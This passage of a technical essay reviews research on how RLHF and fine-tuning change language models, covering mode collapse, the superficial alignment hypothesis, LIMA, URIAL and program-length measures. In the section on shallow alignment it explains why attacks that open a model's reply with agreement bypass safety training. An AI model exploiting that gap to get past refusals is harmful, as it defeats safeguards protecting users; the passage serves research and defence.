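The KL penalty does little to prevent RLHF from shifting many choices toward a certain layout. Raising the probability of one choice from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.37 to the KL divergence, and 20 such changes add 7.4. At β = 0.1, the penalty for all 20 is 0.74 reward points, so they improve the training objective if they raise the average reward by more than that. A response that leads another by 0.74 points wins only about 68% of comparisons, so a moderate preference for the layout is enough to outweigh the penalty.

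### Why answers become more alike

Slocum and colleagues derive what the objective does when people disagree. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward difference of log(p/(1 − p)), and putting it into the formula for the odds gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

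At β = 0.1, training raises the preference odds to the tenth power. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first, the tuned model gives the first about 98% of the time. If 80% prefer it, the tuned model gives it 99.9999% of the time.

They apply the same reasoning to minor choices, such as between two synonyms, and argue that the optimum would use one of them nearly always. This depends on how strong the preference is. If raters split 52 to 48, the tuned model uses the favoured word 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.01. If raters split evenly, tuning doesn't change how the model chooses between the two words.

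Narrowing can also make a model less capable. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, while 60% of the preferred training answers use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. Suppose the reference model uses each method half the time. Ten tries will almost certainly include one with coordinates. At the optimum for β = 0.1, only 1.7% of answers use coordinates, and ten tries have about a 16% chance of including one. The economist Joshua Gans similarly argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) that concentrating a model on one fixed set of preferences helps if they are stable, but imposes what he calls a "capability tax" if people later want different things from it.

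Researchers disagree about which part of the objective makes a model's answers less varied. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because a single number, β, controls both how closely the model follows the reference and how varied its answers are. They split the penalty into two terms with separate weights, so that a developer can increase variety without also keeping the model closer to the reference. In theory, one setting makes the answers match the split among raters, but they got the best results between this setting and ordinary DPO. They suspect that some disagreement among raters is noise, in which case favouring the majority's preference more strongly works like taking a majority vote. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising average reward causes the loss of variety and that the KL penalty only counteracts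 it. The second explanation fits the algebra better, because a higher β makes the tuned model's answers more like the reference model's, and removing the penalty leaves only the top-scoring answers.

Another explanation for the loss of variety concerns the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF uses the "reverse" form, which averages over the tuned model's own answers and so penalises the model little for ignoring some of the good ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) follows this common account and recommends approximating the "forward" form, which penalises the model for missing any answer that should be likely. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find the direction less important. They show that with a weak penalty, both forms tend to define a target concentrated on few answers, so even a model that matches the target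 perfectly will lack variety. If two answers receive equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay as they were before tuning, so a rare answer stays rare beside a common one.

The preference data may also contribute to the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of it to "typicality bias", annotators' tendency to favour text that feels familiar. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* describes their test on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, in which raters favoured the answers to which base models assigned higher probability. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the preference persists when the two answers are equally correct. A reward model that perfectly captured annotators' preferences would reproduce this bias, and more data from the same kind of annotators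 would not remove it.

One can add this bias to the formula. If the reward is the answer's quality u plus a times the logarithm of its reference probability, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + a/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model tells three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, training without the bias leaves these shares unchanged. If a equals β, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. Training has then made the most common joke more common and the other two rarer, which is pure reweighting. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost variety by asking the tuned model for several answers together with their probabilities. Because this changes only the prompt, it suggests that training made the other answers rare without erasing them.

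### Which parts of an answer training changes

The optimum describes whole answers and leaves open which of their tokens training will change. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives this for training that discourages harmful answers. Let h_t be the harm to expect after the first t tokens, averaged over the ways in which the model might continue. The gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the parameters, is then a sum over positions:

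$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t \mid y_{<t}}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The term ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would make a given token more likely. The covariance measures whether the tokens this change promotes tend to lead to more harm. If the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to the gradient.

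Suppose that a reply to a dangerous request is harmless if it opens with a refusal and harmful if it opens with agreement. Young calls the point after which the harm is fixed the "harm horizon" and proves that no later position contributes to the gradient. This would explain why, as Qi and colleagues (2025) observed, safety-trained models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens. It would also explain why attacks that begin the model's reply with agreement succeed, since training never taught the model to refuse after it had started to agree.

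Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well one optimises them. He proposes adding a penalty for failing to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The optimum of this new objective has the same form as π*, with the penalty adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovering. If the base model would recover once in 10,000 times at some point in a reply, the penalty weight at that point must be about 9.2 to give even odds of recovery, and larger if recovery is rarer.

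The mathematical argument assumes a strict horizon, beyond which tokens receive no gradient, and this is an idealisation. A reply that begins with agreement can still turn out harmless, and then later tokens receive some gradient. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, also uses the same weights at every position, so training the opening changes later text too. Young shows in an appendix that these side effects are unrelated to harm beyond the horizon. They could still affect style or structure.

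The score in his derivation does not have to measure harm. If it measures helpfulness instead, h_t is the expected final score after t tokens, and training changes token probabilities wherever the choice of token changes that expectation. If raters like answers that end with a recommendation, training raises the probability of early sentences that make such an ending more likely. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that RLHF teaches a model to head towards a certain ending. The equation therefore predicts shallow changes if the first words decide the score, and changes throughout the answer if the score depends on all of it.

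### What a reward model can add

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, holds that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. Swamy and colleagues apply it to RLHF to argue that the reward model can only lose information about people's preferences, and that the answers the language model samples during training add no new human judgements.

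The judgements contain little information. A ranking of nine answers carries at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, so InstructGPT's 33,000 or so rankings hold at most about 76 kilobytes. But developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, which already encodes knowledge of what a good answer looks like. If a stronger model does the judging, as with some of Olmo 3's pairs, its knowledge can also enter through the labels. The inequality limits only what RLHF can learn from a given set of judgements, so the models involved can contribute information beyond that limit.

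Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO produce the same model. The conditions include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the language model. Training a separate reward model should then bring no benefit, yet in practice it often does.

To find out why, they trained small open models called Pythia to write summaries. One version learned from the human preference pairs by ordinary DPO. For another, a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked 25 fresh summaries per prompt, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The two versions differed only in their training pairs and had the same number of training steps. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the version trained on fresh samples led by 10 to 12 points of win rate across the amounts of preference data they tried. Fresh samples even improved a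 model that had already been through DPO on the same human data.

They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. The best-supported explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches for a model that scores well under that rule. DPO has to search directly for the right way of writing, among many more possibilities.

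If this explanation is right, the advantage of fresh samples should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which left little to plan, and fresh samples raised the win rate by about one point at most. In another, the score was the number of words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human-written one. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Fresh samples brought no gain. The evidence comes from one task and one family of small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals.

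If they are right, the information argument supports the reweighting view less than it seems to. They compare the problem to a maze. A few examples can teach someone to judge a route, because the only rule is that it must reach the exit without passing through a wall, whereas walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A learner that has the rule can find the turns by trying routes, without further information from people. It would end up with a skill that nobody demonstrated, as long as its early attempts sometimes reached the exit.

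## How little information it takes to produce assistant behaviour

Several research groups have argued that post-training adds little. They look for the smallest intervention that makes a base model behave like an assistant, and attribute to the base model whatever the intervention is too small to contain. For example, a 671-word prompt is too short to teach chemistry, tax law and French cooking. If a base model given that prompt can answer questions on all three, its knowledge of them must come from pretraining.

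### A thousand examples

The training set for LIMA, the model introduced with the superficial alignment hypothesis, has 1,000 examples, totalling about 750,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. The questions varied widely, but nearly all the answers had the tone of a helpful assistant.

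They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on this set to produce LIMA, and crowd workers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. The workers liked LIMA's answer at least as much as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% of the time, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than Alpaca, which was the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

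These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won the other 57% of comparisons outright. The result against DaVinci003 is hard to interpret because the two were built on different base models, and LIMA may have started from the stronger one. Only the comparison with Alpaca holds the base model fixed, and it tests the choice of training examples, not preference tuning.

LIMA was fine-tuned without any dialogues, yet it could hold a conversation to some extent, failing in 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set, the new model failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. They concluded that the model had learned to converse during pretraining, since 30 dialogues could hardly have taught it to. The test covered only ten conversations, but the change is too large to be an accident.

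LIMA was less robust than commercial models. Zhou and colleagues concede that an unlucky sample during decoding or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

### Three examples in a prompt

LIMA's training still changed the weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked how far a base model can get without further training. They first measured how often a tuned model and its base disagree. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token.

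The tuned model's chosen token ranked first in the base model at 77.7% of positions, second or third at 14.5%, and lower at the remaining 7.8%. These lower-ranked, or "shifted", tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry", "Remember" and the "1" that opens a numbered list. Words that carried facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, usually ranked first in both models. The models disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Two models tuned by SFT alone had similarly few shifted tokens, so the pattern is not specific to RLHF.

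In this test the base model always continues text that the tuned model has written, never its own. In a 300-token answer, the 7.8% of tokens that the base model ranks fourth or lower come to about 23. The base model can give each of them a probability of at most 25%, so it would choose all 23 on its own less than once in 70 trillion tries. Any particular long answer is improbable, but here many of the unlikely choices are words that open a list, introduce a caveat or begin a closing remark. The two models can therefore agree on most tokens and still write answers with different outlines.

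Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt, called URIAL, to produce the assistant's style without training. It describes a helpful and careful assistant in general terms, then gives three example questions with answers. A typical answer restates the question in a friendly way, gives numbered points with a topic and details for each, and ends with a short summary. One question asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same whatever the user asks.

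GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Model | Base model, plain template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
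| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

On the two stronger base models, the prompt did better than the official tuning. The style of the examples seems to have mattered a lot. The smaller Llama 2 scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples, and 3.72 when each question came with the most similar examples from a store of 800,000. A different set of three restyled examples gave Mistral almost the same average.

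Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on the answers of ChatGPT and similar assistants, which often use lists. They presume that ChatGPT's reward model had learned to favour lists from human feedback. They took the prompt's opening description from the one Llama-2-chat uses. The prompt thus gives a base model a style that other developers had reached partly through preference tuning. The result shows that a base model can adopt this style from little information, but it does not show how much information it took to find out what people like.

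### What the last layer can supply

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a tuned model's advantage comes from restyling alone. Their method depends on how a language model chooses a token. Its layers turn the text so far, x_t, into a list of numbers f(x_t), which records what the model has worked out about the text. A last matrix W turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze the base model's layers f_b and trained only a correction ΔW to its last matrix W_b, so that the scores became

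$$\ell_t = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t)$$

Chen and colleagues fitted the correction to the tuned model's token probabilities, rather than to new example answers, so that it would contain only what tuning had added. It can make "To find" more likely than a heading at the start of an answer, but it cannot change how the model relates one part of a text to another. They call what the correction recovers "superficial knowledge".

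They also put URIAL and the LIMA examples through the same tests, with Llama 2 as the base model.

| Test | Size | Base | URIAL prompt | LIMA examples | New last layer | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 17.7% | 11.4% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 41% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
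| | 13B | 23% | 50% | 51% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 7B | 66% | 7% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 5% | 82% | 0% | 0% |

The new last layer supplied all of the gain in safety, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. Its share of the mathematics gain was smaller in other models, about a quarter for Mistral and a little over a third for a small Qwen model from Alibaba. URIAL and LIMA recovered much less of the gains in mathematics and truthfulness than their chat scores would suggest.

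Chen and colleagues also compared token probabilities position by position. The corrected model was almost identical to the tuned one for the first ten or so tokens, but a gap remained further into the answer. One example of this gap comes from a question about the total cost of a customer's order of three kinds of pastry. The base model adds up the three unit prices and ignores the quantities. With the new last layer, it opens with "To find the total cost", multiplies each price by the right quantity and gets $204, $160 and $330, but then adds them up to $894. Llama-2-chat follows the same steps and gets the correct sum, $694. Here, a change of style alone fixed the method but not the arithmetic. The improved method fits the suspicion of Zhou and colleagues that format helps a model reason.

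The restyling seems much the same across model sizes. Chen and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter models to fit a version of the correction that works on token scores, then attached it to the 13-billion-parameter base model. With it, the larger model gave no harmful answers and solved 16.8% of the mathematics problems, up from 6.6%.

It is less clear that everything the last layer does not account for is "deep". Chen and colleagues define depth by where in the network a change would have to occur, and a layout habit may depend on earlier layers, for example if it requires tracking how many points were announced earlier in the answer. The last layer is also not a small part of the model, with about 131 million weights in the smaller Llama 2, and Chen and colleagues trained the correction on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing. The remainder also reflects all of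 Llama-2-chat's tuning, so we cannot tell how much of it came from RLHF.

### The shortest program

A thousand examples, a prompt and a new last layer are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring all three by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

In their framework, a task T consists of possible inputs with a probability for each, possible outputs, and a rule that scores an output for a given input. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the program length defined earlier, and C(T_δ) is its counterpart for programs that have no model to use. The information that the model contains about the task is then

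$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Since nobody can compute the shortest program, Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs that use a model and recorded each one's length and score. The length included the Python script and any data or weights it needed, but not standard software libraries.

They built programs of three families, which correspond to three ways in which earlier researchers had argued that adaptation is superficial:

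- Data programs store training examples and fine-tune the model on them when they run.
- Parametric programs store a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which they attach to the model.
- Inference-control programs store a prompt and leave the weights alone.

Data and prompts take up very little room because the program compresses them with the model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with 50% probability takes one bit and an almost certain token takes close to zero.

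The base models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics, translation from English to French, and following instructions that software can check, such as writing only in lower case. On their own, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompting programs, and if this was one, the script took up about 3,700 of those bits and the compressed prompt about 650. In translation, a program of 499 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

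Longer programs did better. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, stored training examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. With a 151-kilobyte program, roughly the size of one photograph from a standard image collection, the largest model solved 78.4% of the mathematics problems. Much longer programs did not do substantially better. For instruction following, all three models reached their best scores with programs of a little over a megabyte.

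Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured Chen and colleagues' method on this scale, using Olmo 3. Retraining only the last layer produced long programs that did not score especially well. Shorter programs that used a prompt or changed other parts of the network solved more of the mathematics problems. Little information may therefore be enough to bring out a skill, even when retraining the last layer cannot.

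### Before and after post-training

Taking the same measurements on untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of a model shows what each kind of training contributes. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random weights, no program scored above 1.1% in mathematics. With pretrained weights, the best program scored 67.6%. The fine-tuning data were available in both cases, so the difference comes from pretraining. This is probably the strongest single result in favour of the hypothesis.

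The pretrained model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics and one of about 3 megabytes in instruction following. The post-trained model improved hardly any further with programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that it needs less than a kilobyte to perform strongly.

The most extreme figure is for SmolLM3, whose mathematics score levelled off only at 6.2 gigabytes. The model's 3 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about the same space, so this program was in effect a complete set of new weights. The training set behind those weights compresses to less than 4 megabytes. In principle, a program that stored this data and repeated the training would be over a thousand times shorter. The 6.2 gigabytes is therefore a valid upper limit on the information that mathematics requires, but not an estimate of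 it.

There are also reasons for caution about the collapse. The post-training data of both models included practice material for the mathematics and instruction tests, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, and this could explain part of the effect. The pretrained versions also appear to come from the end of the first stage of pretraining. If so, the models were trained on more general text before post-training began (150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3), and this may explain some of the effect too. Finally, the comparison counts everything from SFT to reinforcement learning as post-training and gives no separate figure for preference tuning.

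### Scores that keep rising

The power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found seems to contradict all this. If a model already has a capability, they argue, a few examples should be enough to bring it out, and further examples should add nothing. In their experiments the score P instead grew with the number of fine-tuning examples D as

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on school mathematics, a is about 19.5 and b about 7.7. The curve gives 36% correct after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by about 1.09. In coding, b is about 23, and a doubling multiplies the score by only about 1.03. Scores keep rising, but each further gain of the same size takes many more examples than the last.

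Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes had nearly stopped declining after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling through the whole training set. These results support the hypothesis for format but count against it for reasoning.

Their most damaging result for LIMA came from fine-tuning one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers, using the instructions that Zhou and colleagues had given their judges, it preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o evidently rewarded a chatbot's style, even when the answer was wrong. The case for LIMA rests on preferences of this kind, and the case for URIAL rests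 on grades from GPT-4. Both show convincingly that a small intervention can produce a chatbot's style, but they are much weaker evidence about problem solving.

Another experiment separates the effect of learning an answer style from that of practising the task. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended and wrote a question about each that needed a second step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023. With the event in the prompt, the base model answered 34 questions correctly, a version fine-tuned on LIMA's examples answered 48, and a version fine-tuned on older two-step questions answered 71. LIMA's general question-and-answer style accounts for some of the gain, and practice at the task seems to account for more.

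Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that Raghavendra and colleagues use "superficial" in another sense. Raghavendra and colleagues ask whether a small intervention brings a model to its best possible score, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask whether it brings the model to a high one. They define the term relative to a target δ because the last few points may take any amount of information. Both findings can therefore be true. Half a kilobyte of information raises Olmo 3's score from below 30% to 72%, but raising it much above 78% may take far more than Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried.

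A large set of examples can also be small when measured in bits. The full mathematics set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used has 395,000 examples, more than fifty times as many as the mathematics set of Raghavendra and colleagues, yet it compresses to less than 4 megabytes. Even thousands of examples are a small addition for a model trained on more than 20 terabytes of text.

The reply succeeds, but it weakens the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues had claimed that a model learns its capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. The new version is that short programs reach high scores on many tasks. Because "short" and "high" have no fixed meaning, it is hard to name a result that would refute it. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the base model with no worked examples in its prompt and one attempt per question, so its low scores do not show what it could do with examples or more attempts.

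None of this involves preference tuning, which provides less information per example. Summarising these and later experiments, Raghavendra says that a little SFT teaches the model the style of step-by-step reasoning, so preference tuning can then use its weaker signal to get the reasoning right. It also incurs a smaller KL penalty because the style is already in place.

### What a short program proves

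When a small intervention produces assistant behaviour, we can infer that the base model already had the knowledge it needed, because a 671-word prompt cannot contain the facts for a thousand different answers. We can much less reliably infer how the base model would behave without the intervention.

The information needed to single out an answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If a model gives an answer once in a trillion tries, singling it out takes −log₂ 10⁻¹², or about 40 bits (five bytes). A 545-byte program could therefore pick out behaviour that nobody would ever see in samples from the base model, so the program's success does not tell us whether the behaviour was common, rare or practically absent in that model.

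A program can also create something by computing for a long time. The human judgements behind InstructGPT hold at most 76 kilobytes, half the length of the 151-kilobyte program. Everything else in its reinforcement learning came from the models and from computation. RLHF may therefore be a fairly short program in this sense, whatever it does to the model. If, as Swamy and colleagues suggest, it combines a simple rule for judging answers with a long search for answers that satisfy the rule, the resulting model could have skills that neither the base model nor the raters' judgements contained in usable form. We could not tell from the program's length whether this had happened. Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly guard against this problem by limiting the hypothesis to tasks that no short program can solve without a model, but they acknowledge that they cannot measure which tasks those are.

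Both sides of the dispute can cite the sharp drop in program length as evidence, but post-training caused that drop. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, and afterwards the model did by default what had previously required hundreds of kilobytes of added data or weights. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training did more than make it easier to reach the scores that the same methods had reached before.

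A base model given the URIAL prompt writes friendly openings, numbered points and closing summaries, but it goes back to continuing text when the prompt is removed. A tuned model writes this way without examples because training has stored the style in its weights.

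## How answers differ in structure before and after tuning

A tuned model writes like an assistant without any examples in its prompt, but we can't tell from this how much of each answer its training has fixed. If training organises whole answers, many answers to the same question should follow one outline.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tuning organises whole answers, mainly with Llama 2 and its chat version. The results are the most direct evidence that it does, although one finding favours the reweighting view.

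### A hundred answers to one question

Li and colleagues took 80 short prompts, such as a question about the main differences between Python and JavaScript, and sampled 100 answers to each from base models and from their chat versions. Base models write more varied text, so their answers would share less wording for that reason alone. To correct for this, the researchers used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and set p to 0.9 for the chat models and 0.7 for the base models. With these settings, 44% of the four-token sequences from the larger chat model were distinct, compared with 49% for its base model. The base model's figure would have been 81% with p at 0.9.

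The chat model's answers still repeated one another. For the average prompt, 60 of the 100 answers shared the same sequence of ten tokens (about seven or eight English words), almost twice as many as for the base model. On average, a quarter of the chat model's answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence. The two models had roughly the same overall variety, so the chat model's variety must have been concentrated in the text between the repeated stretches.

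Answers can share sentences but put them in a different order, so Li and colleagues checked for a shared outline by aligning the 100 answers with MAFFT, a program biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. MAFFT inserts gaps so that matching stretches fall into the same columns. If one answer contains points A, B and C and another contains only A and C, MAFFT leaves a gap in the second where B would be. The chat model's answers overlapped more than the base model's throughout their length, and most of all near the beginning and the end.

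Li and colleagues used these alignments to identify anchor spans, stretches of at least 30 characters that occupy the same position in at least 20% of the answers. They then diagrammed how the answers to each prompt pass from one anchor span to the next, showing at most six spans per prompt. Nearly all the chat model's answers about Python and JavaScript contain the same spans in the same order, with different text in between. The chat model's answers to a question about gene editing also share several anchor spans, while the base model's answers share none. Li and colleagues call this structure an "implicit blueprint" and compare it to a bullet-point outline embedded in the answer.

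The overlap at the end of answers is consistent with tuned models building towards a predictable ending. But a stock closing remark would also produce this overlap, even if nothing earlier in the answer led up to it.

The comparison has two larger weaknesses. First, the chat models had been through SFT as well as preference tuning, so the experiment cannot show which of the two produced the anchor spans. Second, the base model was given only the question, so its 100 continuations may have included forum threads, exam papers and further questions. These would share no outline even if all its assistant-like answers did. A fairer comparison would use a base model with an assistant-style prompt like URIAL. Li and colleagues mention concurrent work by Lake, Choi and Durrett, who found that prompting a base model reproduces some, but not all, of the tuned model's loss of variety.

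### Confidence in its own text

A tuned model can also predict its own answers unusually well. When the Llama 2 chat model continues text it has written, its most probable next token has an average probability of nearly 0.9. For the base model, the figure is well below 0.7 on both its own text and human text. The chat model is slightly less certain than the base model on human text, so tuning has made it more certain only on the kind of text it now writes.

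The chat model's less varied answers do not fully explain its greater confidence. Li and colleagues also had the base model always choose the most probable token, which removes all randomness from its output. The base model was still less confident about the resulting text than the chat model was about its own sampled answers.

Li and colleagues then looked for information about later words in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula for extracting information from the hidden state, to predict tokens one, two and three places beyond the next one. They used the 28th of the 32 layers in the smaller Llama 2 and 100,000 tokens from each of two datasets. The probes predicted future tokens more accurately for the chat model than for the base model.

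This shows that information about later tokens is available, but not that the model uses it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task requires no planning. A model's own earlier output can also make its future tokens easier to predict. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when two language models produced random samples, their hidden states accounted for more of the variation in future tokens as their output accumulated in the context, reaching nearly 80% for one model and almost 100% for the other. Probes may have done well on the chat model simply because its text is repetitive.

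When Li and colleagues swapped the two models' texts, probes on the base model's hidden states predicted the chat model's future tokens better than probes on the chat model's hidden states predicted the base model's. They suggest that the chat model may therefore contain a subset of the base model's information. This fits the reweighting view, in which tuning concentrates probability on part of what the base model could already write.

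However, the asymmetry would also appear if the chat model's text were simply easier to predict in general, as a form letter is usually easier to predict than a novel. A better test would compare how well the two models predict the same answers from the chat model. If the base model did almost as well as the chat model, little in those answers would be new to the base model.

### Worse predictions of other people's text

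The chat models were confident in their own answers but predicted other text less well than their base models did. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues tested tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news, scientific papers and conversations with assistants. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine, even on conversations similar to those used in tuning.

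Overconfidence could have produced this result without any loss of knowledge. If tuning had only exaggerated the differences between likely and unlikely tokens, the model would still rank them in the same order. To check this, Li and colleagues had the models predict the last word of narrative passages and counted only how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one.

| Llama 2 | Correct, base | Correct, chat | Average guesses, base | Average guesses, chat |
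|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 56.7% | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 70 billion | 67.6% | 66.5% | 6.2 | 8.6 |

The order had changed as well, though the larger model got almost as many words right as before.

To test whether the tuned models still had the old ability, researchers trained both the base and tuned models further on text from the same collections used for testing. The tuned models still did worse than the base models. A thousand-token prompt is enough to get a base model to write like an assistant, so the change seems harder to reverse than to imitate.

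It is less clear that the ability was gone. The tuned models started this training behind the base models, which kept improving, and a longer run might have closed the gap. Li and colleagues claim only that recovering the ability isn't trivial. Some of it evidently survives in later models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which continued an unformatted request for a poem much as a base model might.

Worse prediction is compatible with both views. Moving probability towards preferred answers takes it away from other text, so a model that has only reweighted its outputs should predict that text less well. It is surprising that the loss spread as far as predicting the last words of narrative passages, since nobody tunes an assistant on that task. This loss is a side effect of changing weights that the model uses for every prompt.

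### Why an outline might help

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for anchor spans that starts from how an agent plans. In reinforcement learning, the value V of a situation s is the best that an agent can expect from there onwards:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

Here a is an action, R is its immediate reward, P is the probability that it leads to situation s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If every action leads to the same random mixture of situations, the sum is the same whatever the agent does, so planning doesn't help. The agent gains more from planning when it has more control over which situation comes next.

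A language model chooses each token partly at random, so when it begins an answer it cannot fully predict its own later choices. If each token had a 1% chance of taking the answer irreversibly off course, a 300-token answer would stay on course only about 5% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per token, it would do so about 74% of the time. A model can reduce this risk by using familiar stretches of text from which it can predict the rest. Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would favour such stretches because they have earned high rewards before and exploring alternatives is risky. They think any method that trains a text predictor to pursue goals will probably have this effect and make the model somewhat worse at predicting text in general.

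This is a reason to expect anchor spans, but the experiments do not test it. The cause could also be simpler. Raters moderately prefer certain points, and the training objective could make the model include those points in nearly every answer, whether or not doing so helps it stay on course.

### Counting the open paths

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, study the same narrowing and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about its origin. They treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token, and measure how many branches are realistically open. Their branching factor B for a prompt x and a model with parameters θ is

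$$B(x;\theta) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\, H(Y_{1:N} \mid x;\theta)\right)$$

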